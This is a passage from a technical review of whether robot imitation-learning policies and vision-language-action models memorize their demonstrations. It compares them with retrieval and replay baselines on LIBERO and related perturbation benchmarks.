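Validation loss, the error on recordings a network hasn't trained on, is the usual measure for comparing two trained networks, but it did not explain the difference in success rates. On the Tool-Hang task, one flow policy succeeded in 6% of attempts when it computed its action in one step and in 72% when it used three, while its validation loss was nearly the same (0.093 and 0.092).

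This also weakens one of He and colleagues' arguments. In a separate experiment, they trained on two-thirds of their demonstrations and found that validation loss was lowest after about 650 training steps, when the policy still couldn't reproduce its training movements accurately. They concluded that a diffusion policy needs to overfit. The result shows that stopping so early is a mistake. But if validation loss predicts a policy's performance so poorly, its rise after step 650 is also weak evidence that the policy is turning into a lookup table.

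Pan and colleagues propose that the better policies differ in what they do after a small error has taken the robot away from the demonstrated states. Their actions tend to remain similar in kind to what the expert did nearby, a property that Pan and colleagues call manifold adherence. (A manifold here is the surface formed by all the actions an expert might plausibly take, within the much larger space of all possible actions.)

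They measure it as follows. They take a state from a demonstration, add random noise to the expert's action and execute the result in the simulator, which puts the robot in a slightly wrong but physically possible state. The policy then predicts an action a for this new state. The researchers look up the recorded states closest to it and collect the expert's actions there as the columns of a matrix A. Finally, they compute

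min over c of ‖a − Ac‖

which is the distance from the predicted action to the nearest linear combination of the expert's actions. A smaller distance means better adherence.

Suppose an action is three numbers, the movements in millimeters along three axes, and the two neighboring expert actions are (10, 0, 0) and (10, 4, 0). All their combinations have 0 as the third number. If the policy predicts (10, 2, 1), the closest combination is (10, 2, 0), so the off-manifold distance is 1 mm. The first two numbers add nothing to the distance because the average of the two expert actions matches them exactly.

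On Tool-Hang, flow policies had a lower off-manifold distance than regression policies, and so did a simple two-step policy that Pan and colleagues designed to isolate the cause. Its network guesses an action, then takes that guess as input and corrects it. The correction step trains on recorded actions with a little noise added. This policy always gives the same output for the same observation, yet its best checkpoints succeeded in 76% to 92% of attempts. Versions without the added noise or without the second step did clearly worse, so training a policy to correct slightly wrong actions seems to help.

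Pan and colleagues can only conjecture why this would help with precise tasks. They suggest that errors in some directions do more harm than others. When a robot inserts a hook, for example, an error to the side makes it miss the hole, while an equally large error along the line of insertion may only make it arrive a little early or late. If the expert's actions vary mostly in the harmless directions, staying close to combinations of those actions removes mostly harmful errors. The researchers also say they don't know why iterative policies adhere better than regression policies trained on the same data.

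### Can both accounts be true?

Off-manifold distance does not distinguish manifold adherence from memorization. In the example above, a policy that copied the neighboring action (10, 4, 0) would have a distance of exactly zero. So would a policy that predicted (30, −8, 0), which is five times the first expert action minus twice the second and resembles neither. The distance is zero for any linear combination of the expert actions, whether the policy copied a neighbor, interpolated between neighbors or extrapolated far beyond them.

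Adherence can't fully explain success. A nearest-neighbor policy that averages the same neighboring actions also has an off-manifold distance of zero, because an average is a linear combination. Yet Pan and colleagues' nearest-neighbor policy succeeded in at most 12% of attempts. They infer from this that the right actions are not linear combinations of the recorded ones. The test doesn't establish that, because the policy used only positive weights that depended on distance, and other weights might have worked. Either way, a successful policy must also pick the right action among the many that adhere.

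The similarity score from He and colleagues has the opposite limitation: it can be very high even when a movement succeeds because of its small departures from the recording. If neighboring demonstrations are 80 mm apart, a score of 0.96 means that the movement differs from the recording by 3.2 mm on average. That hardly matters for picking up a cup but may decide whether a hook goes in. Averaging over time can hide larger departures. A robot that follows a demonstration exactly for nine-tenths of the movement and then corrects its course by 20 mm has an average difference of 2 mm and scores 0.975, although the hook may go in only because of that correction. A policy on Tool-Hang could therefore score as a near copy and still do something that no table of recordings can do.

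The two groups' findings on variety are also compatible. According to He and colleagues, a diffusion policy's behavior varies because there is slight randomness in which recording it retrieves. Pan and colleagues found little randomness of any kind. They looked for separate clusters of actions in situations where an expert could choose either of two movements, such as pushing a T-shaped block around from the left or the right, but found only one cluster. Replacing a policy's random action with the average of 64 samples reduced success on Tool-Hang only from 80% to 76%. If the policy had been choosing between two very different movements, their average would usually have been useless.

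In a simulated kitchen, the 566 demonstrations complete four subtasks in various orders. Policies without any randomness completed them in about as many different orders as flow policies did, so their order must depend on small differences in what they observe. Pan and colleagues attribute this to sparse data. Two conflicting actions rarely occur at nearly the same observation, so the network learns one action for each region of observations and changes action abruptly between regions. A lookup table would behave in much the same way, but so would a policy that had learned a sensible rule with sharp boundaries.

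The two accounts are compatible if copying depends on how dense the recordings are, as Merger and Goldt found for images. Where recordings are dense, the policy would blend them, and its action could resemble an expert's without matching any one demonstration. The cup policy at the edge of the table and the Tool-Hang policy near the hole would then be doing the same computation on data of different density. Neither group tested this directly, but it agrees with most of what both measured.

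Researchers still disagree about how much the departures from the recordings matter. He and colleagues treat them as nearly negligible, and they probably are for a cup on a table. Pan and colleagues' results suggest that much of the success on Tool-Hang depends on them. One could test this for any policy by replacing each chunk it produces with the closest recorded chunk before the robot executes it. If the success rate stays the same, the departures were unnecessary, and if it falls sharply, the policy was doing more than recall.

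## How much of a benchmark score can retrieval alone reach?

A policy's success rate is easier to interpret next to that of a controller that can only reuse recorded actions. If such a controller reaches 92% on a benchmark, a trained policy's 92% is no evidence that the policy does more than reuse its demonstrations. As on the cup task, though, equal scores don't show that the two work the same way. A retrieval controller may also score low only because its measure of similarity is poor, so its score is a lower bound on what reuse can achieve.

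### Opening doors with nearest neighbors

Pari, Shafiullah and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Representation Learning for Visual Imitation*, built a retrieval controller called VINN (Visual Imitation through Nearest Neighbors). VINN encodes the camera image, finds the k most similar demonstration frames, and has the robot execute the average of their actions, weighted in proportion to exp(−distance). It was meant to work with few demonstrations, not to test whether other policies memorize.

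With 71 demonstrations of opening cabinet doors, VINN opened the doors of the training cabinets in 80% of 30 attempts. Behavior cloning on the same image features succeeded in 53.3%, and behavior cloning that trained the whole network at once never opened a door. VINN's success depended on the image features, since nearest-neighbor retrieval also failed every time with an encoder trained only on general photographs.

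VINN also opened the door in 40% of attempts in what Pari and colleagues call novel scenes, compared with 3.3% for behavior cloning. All of these scenes used one of the training cabinets with parts of it covered. VINN succeeded in 70% of attempts with the signs and handle covered, 50% with one bin covered as well, and none with both bins covered. The demonstrated movements would still have opened the door, so the test measured how well each policy recognized a partly hidden cabinet. Researchers still use VINN as a baseline, for example in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Surprisingly Effective In-Context Robot Learners* (2026).

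### 137,000 stored moments

Grachev and colleagues used the same idea to find out how much of a VLA's LIBERO score retrieval could explain. Their memory holds every second frame of the 1,693 training episodes, which makes about 137,000 entries, each with the action chunk that followed. The policy compares the current observation q with each entry i by a weighted distance:

d(q, i) = Σᵣ (wᵣ / sᵣ) dᵣ(q, i)

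The index r covers the camera images, the robot's own state, the written instruction, the time since the episode began and the recent observations. For each of these, dᵣ is a distance, wᵣ is its importance, and sᵣ is a typical distance that puts the different kinds of information on a comparable scale. The image features come from a standard ResNet-18 that was not trained on robot data.

The policy takes the k closest entries, at most one per episode, and gives each a weight proportional to exp(−d/τ). It outputs the weighted average of their action chunks. For example, if τ = 1 and three entries are at distances 1, 2 and 3, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If their actions move the gripper 10, 12 and 20 mm to the right, the policy moves it 11.4 mm. A smaller τ would bring the result closer to 10 mm, the nearest entry's action.

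The simplest version compares only images, searches only episodes of the instructed task, averages the actions of 8 neighbors and executes the whole chunk before retrieving again. The "multimodal" version uses the full distance, searches all tasks and averages 13 neighbors, giving less weight to those whose actions differ from the dominant group's. It retrieves again at every step and combines the overlapping chunks.

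Neither version trains a network on LIBERO, although Grachev and colleagues tuned settings such as k for success on ten of the 50 starting states of each task. The tuning had little effect on the reported score, since the multimodal version reached 91.6% on the other 40 states and 91.7% on all 50.

The researchers compared these policies with nine public VLAs on LIBERO and on 420 variants from LIBERO-Plus, which alters the same tasks in seven ways, such as changing the camera angle or rewording the instruction.

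| Policy | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.7% | 85.5% | −12.2 |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.5% | 82.6% | −14.9 |
| VLA-JEPA | 97.2% | 74.0% | −23.1 |
| Evo-1 | 95.4% | 71.4% | −24.0 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 94.9% | 80.2% | −14.6 |
| X-VLA | 94.5% | 64.5% | −30.0 |
| **Retrieval, multimodal** | 91.7% | 82.4% | −9.3 |
| π0-FAST | 90.6% | 25.7% | −64.8 |
| **Retrieval, images only** | 88.7% | 75.5% | −13.2 |
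| SmolVLA | 82.2% | 27.9% | −54.3 |
| π0 | 71.9% | 42.9% | −29.0 |

On LIBERO, the multimodal version beat three of the nine VLAs (π0, SmolVLA and π0-FAST), but none of these wins means much. The π0 score seems to come from a fault in the public checkpoint or its setup, because *Dual-Source Latent Memory Weaving for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports π0 only 3.5 points behind the paper's own model, which averages 97.6%. Grachev and colleagues acknowledge that their scores for π0 and SmolVLA are lower than the published ones. The 1.1-point lead over π0-FAST is within the margin of error.

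The other six VLAs did better than retrieval. π0.5 failed in 2.3% of rollouts and multimodal retrieval in 8.3%, more than three times as often. Almost all of that difference comes from LIBERO-Spatial, where retrieval succeeded in 88.0% of rollouts and π0.5 in 97.0%, and LIBERO-Long, where the rates were 81.4% and 96.2%. Retrieval matched π0.5 on LIBERO-Object (99.8% each) and nearly matched it on LIBERO-Goal (97.6% against 97.8%). A near-perfect score is therefore at least some evidence on Long, but not on Object or Goal, that a policy does more than reuse its demonstrations.

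The time limit may also favor retrieval. According to *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026), the default limits in LeRobot, a widely used software library, are just above the length of the longest demonstration in each suite, with as few as 15 steps to spare on LIBERO-Long. A policy that moves at the demonstrator's pace will usually finish, while one that misses a grasp and tries again may run out of time. Grachev and colleagues evaluated LeRobot checkpoints, so the tight limits could affect their comparison if they kept the defaults.

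### What the retrieval policy depends on

Grachev and colleagues then changed one part of the multimodal version at a time:

| Change | LIBERO success |
|---|---|
| None | 91.7% |
| Half of the demonstrations | 88.5% |
| A quarter of the demonstrations | 82.6% |
| A tenth of the demonstrations | 77.4% |
| Only the nearest entry (k = 1) | 78.6% |
| Two nearest entries (k = 2) | 85.2% |
| Instruction ignored | 64.6% |
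| Raw pixels (16 × 16) instead of image features | 57.2% |
| Robot state ignored | 91.4% |

A tenth of the demonstrations, about four per task, was enough to reach 77.4%, which shows how similar LIBERO's test situations are to its training data. *Less is More* similarly reports that training a VLA on 30% of the frames gave the same performance as training on the full dataset, though this is less surprising because neighboring frames are so alike.

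Without the instruction, success on LIBERO-Goal fell to 8.8%, because the images don't show which of its ten tasks the robot should do. Success on LIBERO-Object stayed at 99.6%, because the images alone identify the task.

Copying only the nearest entry (k = 1) lowers the multimodal version's score by 13.1 points, from 91.7% to 78.6%, so much of its competitiveness comes from interpolation. Even 78.6% isn't quite a score for pure memorization, because the policy still combines overlapping chunks from successive steps. None of these versions does open-loop replay, either. The 91.7% therefore shows how well a policy can score on LIBERO by blending nearby recordings, which is a weaker claim than saying that playback can solve LIBERO.

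### Where retrieval falls behind

Retrieval had the smallest drop of any policy on LIBERO-Plus. That sounds like robustness, but the appendix of the study breaks the results down by type of change, and the pattern is less flattering:

| What changes | Retrieval, multimodal | π0.5 | MolmoAct2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 73% | 68% | 73% |
| Robot's starting pose | 58% | 78% | 67% |
| Wording of the instruction | 98% | 92% | 87% |
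| Lighting | 92% | 100% | 95% |
| Background | 97% | 93% | 100% |
| Image noise | 92% | 83% | 75% |
| Object layout | 67% | 83% | 82% |

Each figure comes from only 60 variants, so differences of less than about 15 points may be due to chance. Retrieval does clearly worse than π0.5 on two kinds of change, the robot's starting pose and the layout of the objects, which are the most likely to require a different movement.

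X-VLA scored highest on new starting poses, at 83%, although it was far behind overall. Unlike the other policies, it outputs absolute gripper positions, which may pull the arm back to its usual path, as ALOHA's joint targets do. If so, even this advantage could come from the command format and be weak evidence of what the network has learned.

Grachev and colleagues point out that most LIBERO-Plus changes leave the solution path intact, so retrieval's small overall drop is partly due to the benchmark. The breakdown also suggests that π0.5 and retrieval work differently, since they do poorly on different changes.

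### Are a VLA's actions close to the retrieved ones?

Grachev and colleagues compared the actions directly by running VLAs on LIBERO and computing, at each state a VLA reached, the action the images-only retrieval policy would have taken. They measured agreement by R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared difference between the two sets of actions to the variance of the actions. An R² of 1 means the actions are identical, and 0 means retrieval predicts the VLA's actions no better than a constant guess would.

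R² ranged from 0.63 to 0.93 across eight VLAs. The comparison leaves out X-VLA because of its absolute positions. An R² of about 0.75 isn't strong evidence of copying by itself, because any competent policy will put a bowl on a plate much as the demonstrators did. The researchers therefore made the same comparison for human demonstrations that they had left out of the memory. The people who recorded these weren't copying the stored episodes, but R² was still 0.78. Only agreement above this level could be a sign of unusual closeness to the data, and five of the eight VLAs exceeded it.

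Even that excess can be explained without memorization. Suppose each person's movement is a typical movement plus some individual variation, which accounts for 22% of the variance. A retrieval policy that averages out the individual variation will then match a new person's movement with an R² of about 0.78. A network that has learned the typical movement, whether by lookup or by learning where the bowl is, also lacks that variation, so it will match the retrieval policy almost perfectly.

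Grachev and colleagues also measured the squared distance from each VLA chunk to the nearest training chunk of the same task. The median was 0.62 to 0.99 times the figure for held-out human chunks, so every VLA was closer to the recordings than a new human demonstration was. But a policy that copied stored chunks would have a ratio near zero. If recordings vary independently around a typical movement, the squared distance from a recording to that movement is about half the squared distance to another recording. Ratios of 0.62 and above are therefore more consistent with a policy that produces typical movements than with one that copies individual chunks. On LIBERO, at least, the VLAs' behavior seems closer to interpolation than to recall.

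Actions close to the retrieved ones can still contain useful corrections. Pfeifer, Pronovost and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning*, built a policy that makes such corrections explicitly. It retrieves several neighbors and gives a network each neighbor's state, its action and the difference between that state and the current one. The network outputs an adjusted action for each neighbor, and the policy averages them. If the cup stands 2 cm to the right of a stored position, the network can learn to shift the stored reach by 2 cm. The policy outperformed standard behavior cloning by 15–46% in several simulated domains. A VLA could have learned similar adjustments without explicit memory, and a high R² wouldn't rule that out.

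### Looking up actions with a VLA's own features

To separate a VLA's vision-language backbone from its action part, Grachev and colleagues replaced ResNet-18 in the images-only policy with the backbone's internal features. They tested the backbone both before and after the VLA was trained on LIBERO.

On LIBERO-Plus, fine-tuning made the features better for retrieval in seven of the eight VLAs whose backbones it changed. Retrieval with Evo-1's features rose from 35.5% to 72.6%, about the same as the full Evo-1 policy. With X-VLA's fine-tuned features, retrieval reached 78.1%, while X-VLA itself scored 64.5%. The backbone evidently contained enough information to find a suitable recording, but the action part did not make full use of it. By contrast, π0.5 scored 85.5% as a full policy and only 65.7% when retrieval used its features. Retrieval had less information than the action part, because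 the features came from a single layer and were averaged over large parts of each image. Even so, a gap of 20 points makes it hard to describe π0.5 as only looking up recordings.

The researchers also wanted to judge features without running a robot. Their measure, Local Action Consistency (LAC), tests whether observations that look similar to a network also lead to similar movements:

LAC = 1 − (mean squared action distance to the k nearest entries) / (mean squared action distance to all entries of the same task)

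LAC is 0.8 if the mean squared distance is 2 for the nearest entries and 10 for all of the task's entries. A value of 0 means the neighbors are no better than random moments from the same task. Across different encoders, LAC correlated with retrieval success (r = 0.78) but didn't reliably rank features of similar quality. The odd π0 checkpoint did stand out, as its features had a LAC of 0.55, while all others were between 0.76 and 0.88. Retrieval with that checkpoint's features succeeded 17.9% of the time, down from 86.9% before fine-tuning.

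A retrieval policy using a simple transformation of the ResNet features, trained to raise LAC, reached 93.0% on LIBERO, so 91.7% is not a ceiling for retrieval. Better features may raise the score further.

### Robots that replay on purpose

Some researchers use replay deliberately because it needs few demonstrations. In *On the Effectiveness of Retrieval, Alignment, and Replay in Manipulation*, Di Palo and Johns (2023) gave a robot one demonstration for each of ten objects. When the robot saw an object, it retrieved the demonstration for the most similar object, moved its gripper to the same relative position as in that demonstration, and replayed the recorded velocities without looking again. It succeeded in 80% of attempts on the training objects, 73% on new objects of the same classes and 67% on objects of new classes. For example, it grasped a banana by treating it like a bottle lying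 on its side.

They also tested whether a learned policy would do better than replay once the gripper was in place. On six tasks, replaying one demonstration succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 23% for a network trained on one demonstration and 62% for a network trained on ten.

*Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues, 2025) scaled this up to 1,000 tasks, with one demonstration each, recorded in 17 hours. Its system chooses a demonstration by the instruction and the object's shape, estimates how the object has moved, and replays the interaction from the corresponding position. It succeeded in 78.25% of attempts on these tasks and 68% on 100 tasks with new objects, with clutter on the table and objects in random positions.

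These results make success with moved objects weaker evidence of flexible movement than it seems. A motion recorded in table coordinates works for only one cup position, but the same motion recorded relative to the cup works wherever the arm can reach. The robot still has to locate the cup, which is a real ability, but it can reuse the recorded grasp.

Dreczkowski and colleagues found that replaying a retrieved demonstration was reliable for wiping, stirring and placing, where small errors don't matter, but unreliable for plugging in a plug or hanging up a small key, where an error of a few millimeters makes the attempt fail. Replay often failed with fabric and other soft objects, which respond differently each time. It also could not produce a movement between two recorded ones. But about two thirds of all failures arose before the replay began, when the system picked out the wrong part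 of the image, retrieved the wrong demonstration or misjudged the object's position.

More data may also favor learned policies. In a controlled comparison, the replay system with three demonstrations per task beat every alternative given up to 50. But ordinary behavior cloning was still improving quickly between 10 and 50 demonstrations, and Dreczkowski and colleagues expect it to overtake the replay system eventually.

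A learned policy can replay movements from its training even when nobody designed it to. In *Retrieve, Don't Retrain* (2026), a robot policy trained only to open a cabinet repeated the opening movement when its task was to place a bottle or close the cabinet. It succeeded in one of ten attempts at placing the bottle and none of ten at closing the cabinet. A version that also received retrieved recordings of human hands doing the new tasks had success rates of 80% for the bottle and 30% for the cabinet.

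### Replay from exactly the same start

In *DexArena*, Ping, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured replay without the need for retrieval or alignment. Their benchmark has 30 short simulated tasks for robot hands with many joints. To check their data, they took 4,112 successful human demonstrations, reset the simulator to each recorded starting state and executed the recorded actions again. Of these replays, 3,222 (78%) succeeded. The simulator cannot restore the exact forces between touching objects, and the resulting small differences grow during long contact because replay does not correct them as a person would.

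Replay succeeded in 98% of episodes for opening and closing things and 65% for insertion and assembly. Tasks with more contact between hand and object generally had lower rates. The table compares replay with two trained policies, which started from new random positions and so had a harder job:

| Task | Replay, same start | ACT, new starts | GR00T N1.7, new starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 100% | 98% | 98% |
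| Pour beads into a bowl | 89% | 100% | 78% |
| Insert a plug | 62% | 16% | 6% |
| Dispense liquid from a pipette | 39% | 0% | 8% |
| Scoop a tomato with a spoon | 38% | 44% | 12% |

A trained policy's success at opening drawers is weak evidence of skill, since replay hardly ever fails there once the hand is in the right place. Pouring is more informative, because exact replay failed in 13 of 120 episodes, while ACT succeeded in all 50 attempts from new starts. ACT's advantage must come from something that a fixed sequence of movements lacks, most likely that it keeps observing the scene. A recall policy does that too, so this result rules out only open-loop replay as an explanation.

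## What happens when objects move or the instruction changes?

Blending nearby recordings works almost as well on LIBERO as a good vision-language-action model (VLA), because the test situations closely resemble the recorded ones. A perturbation test changes one feature of a familiar task, such as an object's position or the wording of the instruction, and measures how far the success rate falls.

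A policy that only recalls movements can pass a test that changes the scene or the instruction, unless the change makes the recorded movement wrong. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) calls a change a nuisance perturbation if the same movement still works, as when a bowl changes color, and a counterfactual perturbation if a different movement is needed, as when a bowl and a bottle trade places.

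### LIBERO-PRO

LIBERO-PRO (Zhou et al., October 2025) changes the 40 LIBERO tasks outside LIBERO-90 in five ways. The object test changes the objects' color, texture or size, and the position test swaps their positions. The semantic test paraphrases the instruction, for example from "pick up the bottle" to "grab the bottle". The task test sets a new goal, such as picking up the bowl, that involves only objects and actions from the training data. The environment test moves the task to a different setting, such as another table.

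The table shows results from Zhou and colleagues' leaderboard, averaged over the four suites. OpenVLA is a widely used open model with about 7 billion parameters, and NORA is a smaller one.

| Policy | Object | Semantic | Environment | Position | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 93% | 97% | 68% | 0% | 0% |
| π0 | 91% | 91% | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 96% | 96% | 53% | 21% | 1% |
| MolmoAct | 76% | 86% | – | 2% | 2% |
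| NORA | 71% | 86% | – | 0% | 0% |
| X-VLA | 79% | 97% | – | 1% | 7% |

Recall would produce the high scores in the object and semantic columns, since the recorded movement still works there. The position and task columns are the ones that matter for judging memorization, and OpenVLA scored zero on both in every suite. Only π0.5 did much better on position, with 38% on LIBERO-Goal, 20% on Spatial, 17% on Object and 8% on Long.

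In the task-by-task results on the project's site, *LIBERO PRO Webpage*, π0.5's 38% average on LIBERO-Goal comes from four tasks with success rates of 88% to 98% and six tasks with 0%. Each task has only one rearranged layout, which the rollouts repeat with small variations, so the score means that π0.5 handled four of ten rearrangements. That's a small sample, and the successes may be in layouts where the right movement happened to stay close to a recorded one.

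Failures in the environment column are hard to interpret. Zhou and colleagues warn that changing the environment sometimes also moves the objects on the table at random, so either the new surroundings or a moved object may be the cause.

A success rate also doesn't show what the robot did when it failed, so Zhou and colleagues compared the robot's movement in a familiar task with its movement after they moved the target, removed it, replaced it with an unrelated object, or replaced the instruction with nonsense. In their example, the movements were nearly identical after every change. The robot grasped a can of alphabet soup when it stood in place of the salad dressing, and still made the grasping motion when the target was gone.

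The moved object is the most informative of the four cases, because a better movement was available and the policy didn't make it. When the target is removed, no movement is right, so repeating the familiar one is hardly worse than any other. Ignoring a nonsense instruction may be sensible if the scene shows what the task is. The comparison illustrates these behaviors but doesn't include a count of how often each occurred.

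### Did the new instruction reach the policy?

A simpler possible explanation for the near-zero scores in the task column is that the policy never received the new instruction. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) describes how this happens. LIBERO stores each task in a file, with the instruction both inside the file and in its name. LIBERO-PRO changes the text inside the file but not the name. The program that loads the tasks reads the instruction from the name, so the usual evaluation scripts give the policy the old instruction.

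If an evaluation ran this way, the robot was told to pick up the bottle while the simulator checked whether it had picked up the bowl. A policy that followed the instruction perfectly would score zero. The semantic test would also be meaningless, because the policy would receive the original wording. LIBERO-PRO's maintainers recommend reading the instruction from the simulated environment instead, which avoids the problem. Singh and Kanjilal could not establish which method each leaderboard entry used.

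Singh and Kanjilal point to a re-evaluation of π0.5 that a user posted in the project's issue tracker. With instructions taken from the file names, π0.5 succeeded in 4% of the task tests. With the correct instructions, it succeeded in 26% (53% on the Spatial suite, 22% on Goal, 18% on Long and 10% on Object). Singh and Kanjilal didn't repeat the re-evaluation, so the 26% comes from a single informal source.

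π0.5 therefore usually fails to follow a changed instruction, but the claim that it almost always fails doesn't hold up. Its 26% success rate is still far below its roughly 97% on the original tasks. The changed tasks are possible, since Singh and Kanjilal's own policy, which they trained on rearranged scenes, succeeded in 96% of the task tests on LIBERO-Object, compared with 10% for π0.5.

Two other conclusions hold despite the defect. π0.5 is robust to rewording, since it still succeeded in 96% of the semantic tests when it actually received the paraphrases in the re-evaluation. Its score on the position test, which doesn't change the instruction, was also still low in the re-evaluation, at 27%, close to the 21% on the leaderboard.

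Chen and colleagues also corrected the instructions before testing the public checkpoints of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. In every suite, both models' success rates on the position and task tests were at least 42 points lower than on the original tasks. They were also lower than on either of the nuisance tests, which changed the objects' appearance and the wording of the instructions. These results are better evidence than the leaderboard, and they support the main contrast in LIBERO-PRO's results.

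### Seven kinds of change

LIBERO-Plus, the benchmark on which retrieval performed well compared with VLAs, covers more kinds of change than LIBERO-PRO, but fewer that require a new movement. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten VLAs on these changes. The table gives the average drop in success across the ten, in percentage points, and the drops for two of them. OpenVLA-OFT is an improved version of OpenVLA that also uses a wrist camera.

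| What changes | How | Average drop | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | Up to twice as far away, moved around the scene, or turned by 2–10° | 62 | 37 | 78 |
| Robot's starting pose | Different joint angles | 60 | 60 | 88 |
| Image noise | Blur and other distortions | 40 | 20 | 15 |
| Object layout | Extra objects, or a moved target | 30 | 20 | 24 |
| Lighting | Color, direction, highlights, shadows | 30 | 11 | 15 |
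| Wording of the instruction | Longer or more indirect phrasing | 25 | 16 | 33 |
| Background | New textures on walls and table | 23 | 5 | 16 |

The largest drop, which comes from moving the camera, isn't evidence that the policy memorized movements. The recorded movement would still work when only the camera moves, but the policy no longer recognizes the situation, which could happen whether or not it relies on memorized movements. A wrist camera seems to help because it moves with the arm, so its view stays the same when the other camera is moved. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera lost 78 points, compared with 37 for the version with one.

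A new starting pose is a better test because the arm has to take a different path, at least at the beginning. With this change, π0's success rate fell from 94.2% to 6.6%.

The figure for object layout combines two very different changes, which Fei and colleagues also report separately. Success rates for five of the VLAs, including π0, fell only slightly when the scene included unfamiliar objects, but sharply when the target was in a different place. Evidently these policies could tell the target from the clutter but had much more trouble reaching it in a new position.

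Fei and colleagues also replaced the camera images with black frames. With all cameras black, success fell to nearly zero. With only the fixed camera black and the wrist camera working, the three models they report still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of attempts. A robot that used the instruction to choose one recording and then played it back blindly would have done equally well in the dark, so these policies do use what they see during the movement. (An all-black image is also unlike anything in training, which may account for some of the collapse.)

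According to *ELMO* (2026), in LIBERO-Plus tests that change something other than language, the instruction can contain leftover text from the file name after the task description, such as a code for the camera position. A policy in a camera test may therefore have faced garbled text as well as a new view. It isn't clear how much of the performance drops this explains. *GenPA* (2026) reports evaluations with both the released and the cleaned instructions, but notes that differences from published scores may also come from different checkpoints and settings.

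The best policies no longer show drops as large as those from 2025. *E0.5* (2026) reports 88.8% on all 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants for a policy that learned only from ordinary LIBERO demonstrations. The policy scored 84% both with moved cameras and from new starting poses, so neither failure is inevitable with this training data. The overall score is weak evidence about memorization, because Grachev and colleagues' retrieval policy reached 82.4% on a sample of the same benchmark. The score for new starting poses is stronger evidence, because the retrieval policy reached only 58% there.

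### Going to where the object used to stand

A policy that fails when the target moves might move erratically because the scene is unfamiliar, or it might repeat the movement it learned for the old position. Li (2025), in *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, tested which of these happens in LIBERO-Object, where the robot puts a named product into a basket. The product stands in the center of the scene in five of the ten tasks and in the top right corner in the other five.

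Li deliberately gave each policy the wrong instruction. The instruction was to pick up the cream cheese whenever the right product was in the center, and the alphabet soup whenever it was in the corner. The cream cheese and soup were often elsewhere in the scene, so a policy that followed the words would have gone for them and failed. Instead, π0 picked up the product at the usual spot in 94% of attempts, and three other VLAs did so in 86%, 90% and 99%, so for these policies "cream cheese" worked as an instruction to go to the center.

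Li then moved the targets away from these two spots and gave the correct instruction. All four policies failed every time. The gripper went to the target's old position, picked up whatever was there, and dropped it in the basket. Li calls this spatial overfitting.

The 85% figure sometimes quoted for π0 comes from a third experiment, in which Li altered the model's internal activity as it ran. Li first ran π0 on demonstrations of a task, recorded its internal activity at the words of the instruction, and averaged it. Adding this average back in during a rollout makes the robot do that task, even if the instruction consists only of spaces, with success rates of 81% to 94%. By fading from one task's average to another's, Li could steer π0 through the beginning of one task and the end of a second.

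Li used this steering on four tasks with rearranged objects. In one, the task was to put orange juice on the stove. The juice stood where the wine bottle had stood in the demonstrations, and the wine bottle stood where the cream cheese had been. When Li steered π0 with the internal activity for moving the wine bottle, the arm went to the bottle's old place and picked up the juice. If this activity had represented a wine bottle, the arm would have gone to the bottle's new place, which was within reach.

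The 85% is the average success rate on these four tasks, with ten attempts each. Steering π0 toward one object reliably made it pick up a different one that had taken its place. The figure does not measure how often π0 goes to an old position in ordinary rollouts. The experiment with the wrong instructions is stronger evidence for spatial overfitting because it didn't require interfering with the network.

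### How far can the target move?

None of the four policies in Li's experiments was π0.5, and a test at a few new positions can't show whether success stops abruptly or fades with distance. LIBERO-PRO includes a set of files for measuring this on LIBERO-Object, in which the target moves by fixed steps along one of the table's two axes and nothing takes its place. In November 2026, Singh and Kanjilal ran the public π0.5 checkpoint on them, with 200 rollouts per distance:

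| Target moved by | π0.5, x axis | π0.5, y axis | Unsolvable rollouts (x / y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 100% | 100% | 0 / 0 |
| 7 cm | 91% | 92% | 0 / 0 |
| 14 cm | 59.5% | 61% | 0 / 0 |
| 21 cm | 39.5% | 18.5% | 0 / 0 |
| 28 cm | 10.5% | 7% | 0 / 20 |
| 35 cm | 0% | 0% | 100 / 100 |

Some tasks are impossible at the largest distances. In half of the tasks with a 35 cm shift along the x axis, the object starts beyond the arm's reach. Along the y axis, some shifts push the basket off the table, and one task file doesn't load. The 0% success rate at 35 cm is therefore partly due to flaws in the benchmark. But these flaws don't explain the overall decline, since nearly all of it occurs at shorter distances, before any rollouts become impossible. Leaving out the impossible rollouts changes only one of π0.5's success rates, from 7% to 7.8%.

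Singh and Kanjilal work for a company and were promoting their own policy, which looks better if π0.5 does worse. There are still some reasons to trust the curve. In the same setup, π0.5 solved all 200 unchanged rollouts and 19.5% of those in the position test, close to the leaderboard's 17%. Zhou and colleagues' revised paper has a similar curve, with distances in undefined units. Singh and Kanjilal say that one step of 0.1 units in the released files is 7 cm. If so, Zhou and colleagues found that OpenVLA and π0 failed beyond 14 cm and π0.5 failed beyond 28 cm. Singh and Kanjilal's policy had 86.5% success at 28 cm along the x axis, which shows that most of the shifted tasks are solvable. It had trained on rearranged scenes and π0.5 had not, so the difference between their results is weak evidence about which design is better.

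With a 7 cm shift, π0.5 succeeded in more than nine out of ten attempts, which is hard to reconcile with open-loop replay. If the gripper opens to 8 cm and the product is 5 cm wide, a replayed grasp can be off by at most 1.5 cm in the direction the fingers close. The starting positions in the recordings vary a little, but Zhou and colleagues describe the variation as almost invisible, so a 7 cm shift should make nearly every replayed grasp miss.

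Replaying a recorded motion relative to the object, as Di Palo and Johns's system does, doesn't explain π0.5's results either. A policy that reliably located the product and then replayed a recorded grasp from there would succeed about as often at 21 cm as at 7 cm, as long as the arm could reach. π0.5's success rate fell by more than half between those distances.

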